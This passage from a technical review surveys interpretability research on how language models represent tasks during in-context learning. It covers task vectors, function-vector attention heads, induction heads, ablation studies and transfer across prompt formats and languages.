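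A three-layer model developed task vectors without any special training. Inserting one into a prompt without examples gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing, although ordinary in-context learning was somewhat better. The best vectors came from the second layer. The vectors were most distinct around when further examples stopped improving the predictions, and became less distinct as the prompt grew longer.

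Yang and colleagues found the vectors at the outputs of the examples, but only when no arrow stood between input and output. This fits poorly with Dong and colleagues' theory, in which the vector forms at the arrow. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models use the arrow because they have already learned its meaning, whereas for a new model it is just a placeholder.

In deeper models, the information about the task was spread across layers. In an eight-layer model, the extracted vector performed almost at chance, even though the model still learned well from examples. So a model can learn in context without forming one state that stands for the examples.

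Yang and colleagues could produce such a state by training for it. They added a second term to the loss, which measures the error when the model has only a new input and the state τ from a chosen layer:

loss = error with the examples + error with τ alone

With this term and a middle or late layer, the vector performed almost as well as the examples. In-context learning was no worse, and the models performed better when the rule changed partway through a prompt.

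A different account of the blending comes from Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on a fixed set of random processes, such as rolls of differently weighted dice, and found that middle-layer states were approximately

h ≈ μ + β₁θ₁ + … + β_Kθ_K + ν

where μ is the average state, θₖ is the vector for task k, and ν depends on the current token. The weights β sum to one and closely follow the probability of each task given the evidence so far, as calculated by Bayes' rule. Setting the weights to random values moved the predictions towards the corresponding mixture of tasks. On this account, the state blends tasks that the model already knows, whereas Dong and colleagues describe a blend of examples.

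Models trained on many tasks could also handle new ones, but they used a nearly separate set of directions for them. Removing the task-vector directions eliminated most or all of the gain from context on the main training tasks, but reduced the gain on new tasks by at most 13%. Removing the other directions had the opposite effect. Any pretrained model has been trained on examples of "country to capital", so the task-vector mechanism seems more relevant to factual relations. Yan and colleagues found similar geometry in 11 of 12 pretrained models, on word tasks such as antonyms and English to French, but they didn't intervene on those models to check whether it matters.

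### Splitting a task vector into parts

Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, split the task vector by its effect on the possible answers. They studied classification, where the answer is one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Their task vector v is the average difference between the final-token states with and without task information, given as either examples or an instruction.

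They write it as

v = v_TR + v_TL + v_rest

The first part, for task recognition, should tell the model which words are possible labels. The second, for task learning, should help it choose between them. If w_k is the model's output vector for label k, and there are K labels, the corresponding directions are

d_TR = w₁ + … + w_K

d_TL(y) = w_y − (average of the other labels' vectors)

where y is the correct label. Horiba and colleagues find the first two parts by projecting v onto these directions, and v_rest is what remains. The output vectors belong to the last layer while v usually comes from an earlier one, so they weight the projection by how strongly each direction would affect the label probabilities.

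They tested the parts separately on two tasks, judging whether reviews are positive and whether sentences are subjective. Changing the recognition part altered the model's preference for the labels over all other words but barely affected which label it preferred. Changing the learning part altered the model's preference between the labels and, to some extent, its preference for the labels over other words. Strengthening the recognition part didn't always strengthen its effect.

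The name "task learning" may overstate what this part does. The experimenters add the same vector to every review, so it mostly pushes all reviews towards the same label, at least before later layers process it. It is probably closer to a correction for the model's bias than to knowledge of how to judge a review.

Horiba and colleagues then searched for better strengths α and β in αv_TR + βv_TL + v_rest. In two Llama models and four classification tasks, the adjusted vectors beat the originals on new data in all 16 comparisons. Most vectors from examples gained between 2 and 15 percentage points. Some vectors from instructions gained far more, in one case rising from 0.4% to 84.2%. But adjusting the vectors along random directions often helped too, and it helped vectors from examples nearly as much.

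Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained task vectors directly and found that they outperformed extracted ones and worked at any layer, including layers where extraction works poorly. As with steering in general, better performance is weak evidence about how the model organises the vector.

None of the tasks in the decomposition study is a factual relation, and the method would need some changes to handle one. "Capital of" has a different answer for almost every country, so the contrasts that favour Paris, Tokyo and Rome would largely cancel in an average over countries. The average would mostly contain the recognition part, which is a general preference for capital cities. The model would still have to get the right city from the country.

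## Function vectors: the attention heads that carry the task

A task vector is a whole hidden state, so it includes traces of the prompt's format, the dummy query and much else besides the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small set of attention heads supplies much of the task information in that state. They called the sum of these heads' average outputs a function vector.

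In a simpler first test, they averaged GPT-J's final-token state over many prompts with examples of antonyms, then added this average to the state of a prompt that contained only a new word. When they added it at layer 12, the model gave the antonym 24.3% of the time. The averaged state therefore contained some information about the task, and the next step was to isolate it.

### Finding the heads

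Todd and colleagues searched only the attention heads, because only attention can bring information from the examples to the final token. Let a_h(p) be what head h adds to the residual stream at the final token of prompt p. For each task t, they ran the model on 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, all of which the model answered correctly, and averaged each head's output:

ā_h(t) = average of a_h(p) over the prompts for task t

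The average keeps what the prompts have in common and blurs the particular countries or words.

They then shuffled the outputs of the examples, as in "France → Tokyo, Japan → Cairo, Egypt → Paris, Italy →". This prompt still contains countries and capitals, but the pairs no longer follow a rule, so the model is less likely to answer "Rome". While the model processed a shuffled prompt p̃, they replaced the output of one head with its average from the correct prompts. The head's causal indirect effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer y:

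CIE(h | p̃) = P(y | p̃, with a_h replaced by ā_h(t)) − P(y | p̃)

They averaged this over 25 shuffled prompts per task and then over all tasks (18 in GPT-J) to get the average indirect effect, AIE(h). The heads with the highest values form a set A, and the function vector for task t is the sum of their averages:

v_t = Σ ā_h(t), for all h in A

An invented example with three heads and two tasks shows the arithmetic. Suppose the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.10 on a shuffled capitals prompt and "went" a probability of 0.20 on a shuffled past-tense prompt.

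| Head replaced | P("Rome") | Effect | P("went") | Effect | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | +0.08 | 0.24 | +0.04 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.11 | +0.01 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.12 | +0.02 | 0.26 | +0.06 | 0.04 |

If we keep two heads, they are A and C. Suppose their average outputs on correct capitals prompts are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The function vector for capitals is their sum, (2, 1, 2). We use the same heads for every task, and only their outputs differ. On past-tense prompts, they might average (0, 3, 1) and (1, 0, 0), which gives (1, 3, 1).

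Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. Most of these heads are in the early-middle and middle layers. Each head has a small effect on its own. The strongest raised the probability of the correct answer by about 0.05 on average in GPT-J and about 0.04 in Llama 2 70B. Testing one head at a time may miss heads that matter only in combination.

At the final token, the selected heads attend mostly to the outputs of the examples. In their study of how examples add up, Wang and colleagues found a preference for unambiguous examples. A word that stays the same when capitalised, for instance, is ambiguous because it could also illustrate copying. The preference seems to come from the attention keys, since it disappeared when they replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from clear ones.

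### Accuracy without examples

Todd and colleagues test a function vector by adding it to the final-token state about a third of the way through the network (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B). The table gives average accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, country to capital, English to French, past tense and plurals. GPT-NeoX is an open model with 20 billion parameters.

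| Model | Vector added | Shuffled examples | Query alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | Average state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | None | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | Function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten examples. The 57.5% is therefore the share of those successes that the vector reproduced in GPT-J, not GPT-J's accuracy with the vector on all queries. Counting all queries instead lowered GPT-J's accuracy only slightly, and only on a few tasks.

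The 9.5% for the average state doesn't show that Hendel and colleagues' task vectors are poor, because Todd and colleagues added the average to the receiver's state, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced that state. Adding roughly doubles whatever the two states have in common. A function vector causes less of this doubling because it contains the output of only a few heads. The layer may matter too, since the 24.3% for antonyms came from layer 12 and the comparison in the table seems to use layer 9.

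Country to capital gave the best result of the six tasks in GPT-J, at 83.2% in a related experiment. Past tense was the worst, at 19.7%, although Hendel and colleagues' task vector had handled it perfectly in LLaMA 13B. Part of the problem may be that a function vector combines the outputs of heads from several layers and adds the result at a single layer. When Todd and colleagues instead added each head's average output at its own layer, past tense improved, English to French got worse, and most other tasks stayed about the same.

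On 34 other tasks, average accuracy with the query alone was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J the vector had little effect on four tasks: synonyms, sentiment, lowercasing a word, and naming the sport a person plays. Naming a person's sport is a factual relation much like "capital of", so the result for capitals doesn't hold for every relation.

### Ordinary sentences

The vector also works in sentences that look nothing like a list of examples. The next table shows how often GPT-J produced the correct capital within ten tokens.

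| Beginning of the sentence | No vector | With capitals vector |
|---|---|---|
| A couple of years ago I visited [country], and | 3.9% | 56.7% |
| If you ever travel to [country], you have to visit | 23.2% | 70.4% |
| When you think of [country], | 7.4% | 72.4% |

With the vector, for example, GPT-J continued the first sentence with St. George's for Grenada and Ulaanbaatar for Mongolia. This test is more lenient than predicting the next token, because the model has ten tokens in which to mention the capital and Todd and colleagues add the vector at each of them. But the sentences don't request a capital, so the request must have come from the vector.

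One of the antonym tests used a prompt that named the opposite relation, "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". GPT-J gave an antonym in 52.7% of cases with the antonym vector inserted, compared with 2.4% without it. For instance, it completed the prompt for "erroneous" with "correct". As in Agarwal's conflict test, the inserted relation overrode the one named in the prompt, but here the inserted relation came from worked examples.

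Function vectors sometimes have effects beyond the intended task. After translating a single English word, GPT-J sometimes wrote the rest of the sentence in French. Repeatedly adding the vector may cause this, or the vector may encode a general switch to French as well as the instruction to translate one word.

### What the later layers contribute

Function vectors work best when added in the early and middle layers. Their effect drops sharply to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the network, which in Llama 2 70B is after layer 48. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers computation in later layers and doesn't produce the answer by itself. If a vector for naming capitals simply raised the scores of capital cities, it should still do so near the end of the network.

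The drop has other possible causes. The residual stream usually grows with depth, so a vector of fixed length changes late states proportionally less. Late layers may also encode relations differently from the early-middle heads that supply the vector. Agarwal's relation directions, by contrast, remained effective in the late layers, but Agarwal's prompts already included a request for a fact about the subject, so the model had probably retrieved information about the subject by then. A prompt containing only the word "Italy" does not require the model to retrieve anything.

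Disabling later heads tests the conclusion more directly. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used a rule called ABA, in which the third item of a sequence repeats the first. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a function vector at layer 12 raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. With the vector still added, disabling nine heads that read out the answer reduced accuracy to 13%. For a similar rule, ABB, it reduced accuracy from 89% to 29%. Most of the vector's effect therefore depends on those heads. The vector was added at 25 times its normal strength, but random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to 0.5%, so its size doesn't explain the gain. These heads only have to copy the answer from the prompt, and other components may matter more when the model has to recall a fact.

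Todd and colleagues also measured which words the vector promotes. When the input was South Africa, the capitals vector raised the log-probability of the first token of "Pretoria" by 4.7, which multiplies the probability by about 110. It raised "London" by only 1.3, although London is among the top five words when the vector is decoded directly. The effect therefore depends on the country, but it isn't specific to Pretoria, because the first tokens of Johannesburg, Durban and Cape Town rose by 3.9 to 4.2.

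Antonyms provide a separate argument against a simple shift towards the answer. Suppose adding a fixed vector v to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small". The same shift would have to turn "small" back into "big", so

big + v = small and small + v = big

If adding a constant vector v turned a word into its antonym and also turned the antonym back into the word, 2v would have to be 0 and the two words would be identical. Yet a single antonym function vector works in both directions, as Dong and colleagues also found for task vectors. Similarly, a constant shift couldn't go round a cycle and return to the start, but a "next item" function vector made GPT-J answer Monday for Sunday, January for December and a for z, where the unmodified model just repeated the query.

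### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a function vector has separate parts for separate aspects of a task, arithmetic should be able to recombine them. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They had vectors for copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France) and giving the capital of the first (Rome), and used them to build a vector for the capital of the last (Paris):

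last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

Subtracting first-copy should remove the instruction to use the first item and leave "capital of". The table compares this composed vector with giving the model ten examples of the full task, and with a function vector taken directly from such examples. Accuracy here covers all queries, including those the model gets wrong when given examples.

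| Task on the last item | Model | Ten examples | Direct vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | GPT-J | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 86% | 73% | 37% |
| | Llama 2 70B | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Product to company | GPT-J | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 47% | 44% | 60% |
| | Llama 2 70B | 49% | 34% | 34% |
| Antonym | GPT-J | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 53% | 26% | 17% |
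| | Llama 2 70B | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| English to French | GPT-J | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 75% | 32% | 12% |
| | Llama 2 70B | 84% | 13% | 17% |

In GPT-J, the composed vector for capitals worked better than prompting with examples of the combined task. GPT-J seems to have trouble inferring that task from examples, so a vector built directly from them would have the same problem. The composed vector avoids it because it is built from three simpler tasks.

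English-to-French translation failed in Llama 2 70B even with the direct vector, so the problem there isn't specific to composition. In Llama 2 13B, the direct vector for capitals worked well, but the composed one lost half its accuracy. The same composition succeeded in both a smaller and a larger model, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works where it does because the model chooses a word from the prompt and transforms it in separate processes. If so, their experiments provide little evidence about combining two transformations. *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) tested this by adding a vector for antonyms to one for English-to-French translation to get French antonyms. The sum remained competitive, but a vector optimised for the combined task did better. Both original vectors were also trained, so the result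 is weaker evidence about how the model itself represents tasks.

### Removing the heads

The experiments so far test whether a vector is sufficient by inserting it. To test whether a model needs the heads that produce the vector, Yin and Steinhardt removed them while the model read ten correct examples (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025). They studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

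They compared these heads with induction heads, which many researchers had regarded as the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes that following token more likely to come next. After "A: Z, B: K, A:", it would promote Z. It can copy an answer that is already in the prompt, but copying can't complete "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Italy →" because the prompt doesn't contain "Rome".

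Yin and Steinhardt ranked function-vector heads by their average indirect effect on 26 tasks, and induction heads by how strongly they show this attention pattern on repeated random tokens. They then disabled the top 1 to 20% of a model's heads in either ranking and measured accuracy on 19 other tasks. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average over all tasks, which removes information specific to the current task.

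Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference was larger in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% of both the function-vector and induction rankings, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two rankings correlate. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile as induction heads, and vice versa. Todd and colleagues had similarly found that three of the ten heads they selected in GPT-J showed clear induction behaviour.

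Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the removals without the overlapping heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads outside the top 2% of function-vector heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads outside the top 2% of induction heads still lowered it a great deal. This is good evidence that models need at least some function-vector heads to learn from examples.

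The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt select them because they raise the probability of correct answers, but select induction heads only for where they attend. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it. All the tests also use prompts with worked examples, so they don't establish that a model needs function-vector heads when a prompt names the relation, as in "The capital of France is".

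*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reached a different conclusion. In Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, removing a few induction heads lowered accuracy on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of guessing. On language tasks, the same change removed most of the benefit of examples. Overlap between induction heads and function vector heads may explain part of the difference, since Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment also showed damage from removing induction heads. Pattern tasks also depend more on matching and copying than naming a country's capital does.

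How important each type of head appears also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that induction heads drive in-context learning, measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, this measure depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads. Copying repeated phrases helps a model predict a long text much more than it helps with a list of countries and capitals.

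Induction heads may also contribute in a way that accuracy alone doesn't measure. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied classification tasks, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They ranked heads by their contributions to task recognition and task learning, the same division Horiba and colleagues made within the task vector. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% for task recognition but only around the top 50% for task learning. Induction heads seem to help the model recognise which answers are possible, while other heads choose between them. This help probably matters less with capitals, because the examples don't provide a short list of labels to copy.

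### How the heads develop in training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

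Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a one-billion-parameter model in a way that discouraged induction. The training loss excluded every token that completed a pair already seen in the text, which was 31.7% of all tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Only one of its 128 heads ever showed strong induction behaviour, compared with 12 in the normal model.

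It still learned tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Its average accuracy over 34 such tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When no example shared its answer with the query, the new model scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. The new model also developed function-vector heads, which still mattered for these tasks. Models therefore don't need a large set of strong induction heads before they can develop function-vector heads. Some weak induction behaviour remained, so a milder version of Yin and Steinhardt's idea could still be right. The low accuracies also limit how far the result extends to more capable models.

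### Heads that work against the answer

Removing a group of heads can understate their importance if some of them suppress the correct answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) tested three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a task where they had to infer a rule about pairs of numbers from labeled examples and answer A or B. Among the heads that respond to the example labels, some, which Wang calls writers, supported the correct label, while others, the cancellers, suppressed it.

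In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one by 0.25. Removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. An experimenter who only removed both together would conclude that they do nothing. Across six combinations of model and rule family, removing only the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

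The roles partly depend on the task. Two groups of cancellers from the smallest model also slightly suppressed the correct answer on country-capital prompts, but one of these groups strongly supported the correct answer on antonym prompts. The models applied the original two-label rules with only 55 to 61% accuracy, where chance is 50%, so the finding needs testing where models do well. Wang also selected heads by a different method from Todd and colleagues, who keep the heads with the highest positive effects. Their method should exclude most cancellers from a function vector, but also hide them from anyone who studies only the selected heads.

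### Negation in unseen sentences

Most of these tasks turn one word into another. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested whether function vectors also work when the answer depends on the structure of a sentence. The tests used GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, with review sentences containing word combinations that didn't appear in the examples.

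In one task, the model had to find the negating word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". In the other, it had to find that word's scope, the part of the sentence it negates. The model gave the scope by copying it out, putting it in brackets or naming its last word. Like Todd and colleagues, Yanaka and Yamamoto counted only sentences that the model got right with ten examples.

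For the negating word, function vectors and task vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B at their best layers. For scope, accuracy was between 0 and 50%, depending on the model, vector and format. These are percentages of the cases that the model itself got right, so the poor results for scope don't simply reflect sentences that the model couldn't handle.

The success with negating words is weak evidence that the vector encodes an instruction to search for negation. Always answering "not" would be right for 64.7% of the test sentences, while GPT-J scored 62.0% and Qwen3-4B 64.3% with ten examples. A vector that mostly promoted the word "not" could therefore also do well.

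The failure on scope also has more than one explanation. Two of the formats require several words, and a function vector may set up the first word without guiding the rest, even though Yanaka and Yamamoto kept adding the vector as the model wrote. Naming the last word mostly avoids this problem, yet function vectors had very little effect on that format in GPT-J. Task vectors did better than function vectors on scope, and worked at later layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that replacing a state, unlike adding a vector, can overwrite what earlier layers computed. The whole state may also contain information about the task that the ten selected heads don't supply.

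The model also can't recall the scope of a negation the way it can recall a country's capital. It has to compute the scope for each new sentence, and a fixed vector may not be enough to trigger that computation.

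## Whether the vector stays the same across wordings, formats and languages

Researchers extract most function vectors from prompts that contain worked examples. An ordinary factual prompt, such as "The capital of France is", names the relation instead. If the model forms the same code for "capital of" in both cases, the results on function vectors also apply to ordinary sentences. But the model could form different codes that have the same effect.

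### Examples and instructions

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of prompting a model to do a task. One gives examples of the task, and the other gives a written instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", followed by the name of a country. The researchers used 50 simple tasks and focused on the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. A larger Llama model wrote the instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each task.

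Todd and colleagues identified the relevant attention heads by patching their outputs into prompts with shuffled examples. An instruction has no examples to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with random tokens, a fragment of Wikipedia or an instruction for another task, matched for length and probability. They built an instruction vector from the 20 heads with the largest effects. Adding this vector when the model was given only a query raised average accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, so instructions, like examples, produce a compact vector that works when they are absent from the prompt.

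The top 20 heads for examples and for instructions were mostly different, with 7 in common in both 3B models and 4 in both 8B models. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so some of the mechanism is shared, but not much. The models did about equally well with either kind of prompt (75 to 85% with ten examples, 71 to 85% with instructions), so the difference in heads doesn't come from one kind of prompt failing.

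The overlap may be somewhat larger than these counts suggest. The top 20 example heads had, on average, two to five times the effect of the top 20 instruction heads. If an instruction works through many heads with small, similar effects, noise partly determines which of them make the top 20.

Davidson and colleagues also built hybrid vectors, using either instructions or examples to choose the heads and the other kind of prompt to produce those heads' outputs. Heads chosen with instructions, with outputs taken from examples, mostly worked better than the reverse. They conclude that instruction heads play a minor part in learning from examples, while example heads are less useful for following instructions.

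This asymmetry is doubtful. Outputs from examples make stronger vectors anyway, which could explain why the first hybrid did better. The head scores suggest the opposite asymmetry when each is compared with the best heads for the same kind of prompt. Instruction heads had 16 to 25% of the effect of example heads on prompts with examples, while example heads had 28 to 50% of the effect of instruction heads on prompts with instructions.

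Adding both vectors at once gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in three of the four models. Part of this gain comes from making a larger change to the activations, since adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases. The rest could come from the two vectors carrying different information.

Training also affects the instruction vector. With instructions in the prompt, the base version of OLMo 2 7B reached 82% accuracy and the supervised fine-tuned version reached 84%, but the fine-tuned version gave clearly better instruction vectors. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how compactly the model represents a request more than whether it can follow one.

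### Heads that describe the task in words

The instructions in that study still came before a question-and-answer layout. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sentences such as "The capital city of Japan is" with lists such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

Yang and colleagues also chose heads differently, by applying the logit lens to each head's output and looking for words that describe the task. They call the heads they found this way lexical task heads. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, one head in layer 16 gives "cities" for both prompts about Japan, and "companies" for "The company that produces Mini E is". On average over 17 tasks, 73% of the heads they found for a task appeared with both kinds of prompt.

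The criterion is lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words fits the task in at least 10% of the prompts. "Cities" also describes the kind of answer as much as the relation, so a request for a country's largest city might produce the same word.

Patching gives stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the outputs of these heads over one kind of prompt, scaled them up and added them to a bare query such as "Japan:". Outputs from sentence prompts and from example prompts raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, didn't have the same effect. So at least part of the request has a form that works whether it came from a sentence or from examples. How much this part matters depends on the task, as the heads recovered between 10 and 90% of performance.

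This is compatible with the small overlap that Davidson and colleagues found in the same model, because they selected heads by their effect on the answer, whereas Yang and colleagues selected heads whose output is readable as a description of the task. Yang and colleagues regard these heads as a separate mechanism from function vectors, and a model could use both.

The two kinds of prompt may also produce the same signal at different strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms varied up to fourfold with the wording and the number of examples. Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more of the lexical task heads, and more strongly. Patching in stronger head outputs corrected some of the wrong answers.

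An ambiguous example had the opposite effect. In a list of products and their makers, the example "Hwasong-6: North Korea" was ambiguous because North Korea could be either the maker or the country. Including it weakened the heads for makers and strengthened those for countries, and the model then answered "America" for a fictional car made by Dodge.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) suggests another reason for caution about applying results from lists of examples to ordinary sentences. The study looked for function vectors at other tokens in the lists, choosing the heads and layer separately for each token, and found effective ones almost only at the colons before the answers. In "The capital of France is", the word "is" also comes just before the answer, but it isn't part of a repeated layout.

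### Concept vectors

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, kept the worked examples but changed their format, using English word pairs, French or Spanish word pairs, and English multiple-choice questions. They tested seven relations (antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural), none of which is a factual relation like "capital of". They used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

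They found the function-vector heads by patching, as usual. They then searched separately for heads that represent a relation in the same way in every format. For each head h, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts i and j. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They compared these values with a table D, where Dᵢⱼ is 1 if the two prompts illustrate the same relation and 0 if they don't:

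score(h) = rank correlation between cos(a_h(pᵢ), a_h(pⱼ)) and Dᵢⱼ

A head scores well if its outputs are similar for antonym prompts in English and in multiple-choice format, but different for antonym and plural prompts. Adding the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector. The search does not include a test of whether a head affects the answer.

The top five heads under the two methods did not overlap in any model. Among the top 20, the overlap was one head in Llama 3.1 8B, none in Llama 3.1 70B, four in Qwen 2.5 7B and one in Qwen 2.5 72B. The overlap is larger further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods shared 28 of their top 100 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

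Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions. They still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of its letter, so the letter answers alone probably don't explain the difference. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, partly because Opiełka and colleagues selected the attention heads for this property.

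Steering is a more independent test. The prompts gave three examples of antonyms, two of English-to-French translation, then a new English word. The model tends to continue translating. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows the largest increases in probability, in percentage points, after adding antonym vectors taken from each of the three formats.

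| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French prompts produced "su" and "dou", the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux* (French for sweet and mild), so it carried both the relation and the language. The one from multiple-choice prompts mainly produced the bracket that opens an answer such as "(b)". Across the other relations, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects.

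In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. These function vectors seem to carry a general signal to use a foreign language. With concept vectors, the output language matched that of the receiving prompt. For example, an antonym vector from English examples made the model favour the Spanish antonym in Spanish prompts, such as *muerto* for *vivo*.

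Opiełka and colleagues chose the number of heads and the steering strength on antonym prompts, so the "salty" example shows the method at its best. Another limit is that the best setting in Llama 3.1 8B used a single head at ten times its normal strength.

Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They can strengthen a relation already in the prompt but, unlike function vectors, can't introduce one. Models seem to have a relation code that is the same in every format, but its role in producing the answer is unclear. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that it may help the model detect the task or serve as a backup.

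*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports an even stronger dependence on the form of the output. There was no transfer between converting a word to upper case and doing the same with a full stop added, even though the operation is the same. There was also none between giving a word's length as "5" and as "five", although transfer reached 90% between formats with a similar structure. These cases are less relevant to factual sentences, where rewording usually leaves the answer, such as "Paris", unchanged.

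### Vectors that work in other languages

*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) uses translation to test whether a vector depends on language. The researchers took vectors from examples of English words translated into French, German or Spanish. They added each vector to prompts without examples for 120 English words and checked for the correct translations in ten languages. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model.

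Each vector improved the average rank of the correct translations in all ten languages. The gains were largest for Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, whose translations started furthest down the list. For the word "password", one of the vectors in Gemma raised the Italian *parola* most, followed by French, Spanish and Russian words, although none of the vectors came from Italian or Russian examples.

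The vectors for different translation directions also shared most of their top 10 heads, with 8 in common in Gemma, 7 in Llama and 6 in Tiny Aya. Davidson and colleagues found that examples and instructions shared only 7 of 20 heads in Llama 3.2 3B, so changing the target language seems to affect the choice of heads less than replacing examples with an instruction does.

Laiyk and colleagues then removed the vector's direction from the residual stream. Correct translations ranked lower as a result, including in languages other than the one that supplied the vector, while scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one or two percentage points. This is useful evidence that the direction is necessary for translation, and most steering studies lack such evidence.

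A better rank is a weak measure of success, because a word that moves from 10,000th to 5,000th place still has almost no chance of being the answer. A vector for a relation such as "French translation of" has also partly failed if it works in every language, because it has lost the information that the answer should be in French. The experiment therefore shows that the models share a translation signal across languages, but not that this signal specifies the whole request.

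Fierro and colleagues took the final-token state from ordinary factual sentences in English and patched it into sentences in other languages. When they patched the state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish for "The official language of France is" at middle layers, the model often answered *París*, combining the relation from the English sentence with the language of the Spanish one.

Although both sentences are about France, the patch is unlikely to have moved the idea of Paris for later layers to put into Spanish. In another test, the same English donor was patched into a Spanish question about Germany's capital, and the model rarely answered *París*. Later patches often produced Germany's capital in English, so the state by then carried the donor's language but not yet its answer.

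In XGLM and EuroLLM, patching in middle-layer states from English prompts about the same relation barely lowered the probability of the correct answer for most languages, and sometimes raised it. The English state for "capital of" could therefore replace the state the model had formed from a prompt in the other language. In mT5, the relation and the language reached the final token at about the same layers, and the experimenters couldn't separate them.

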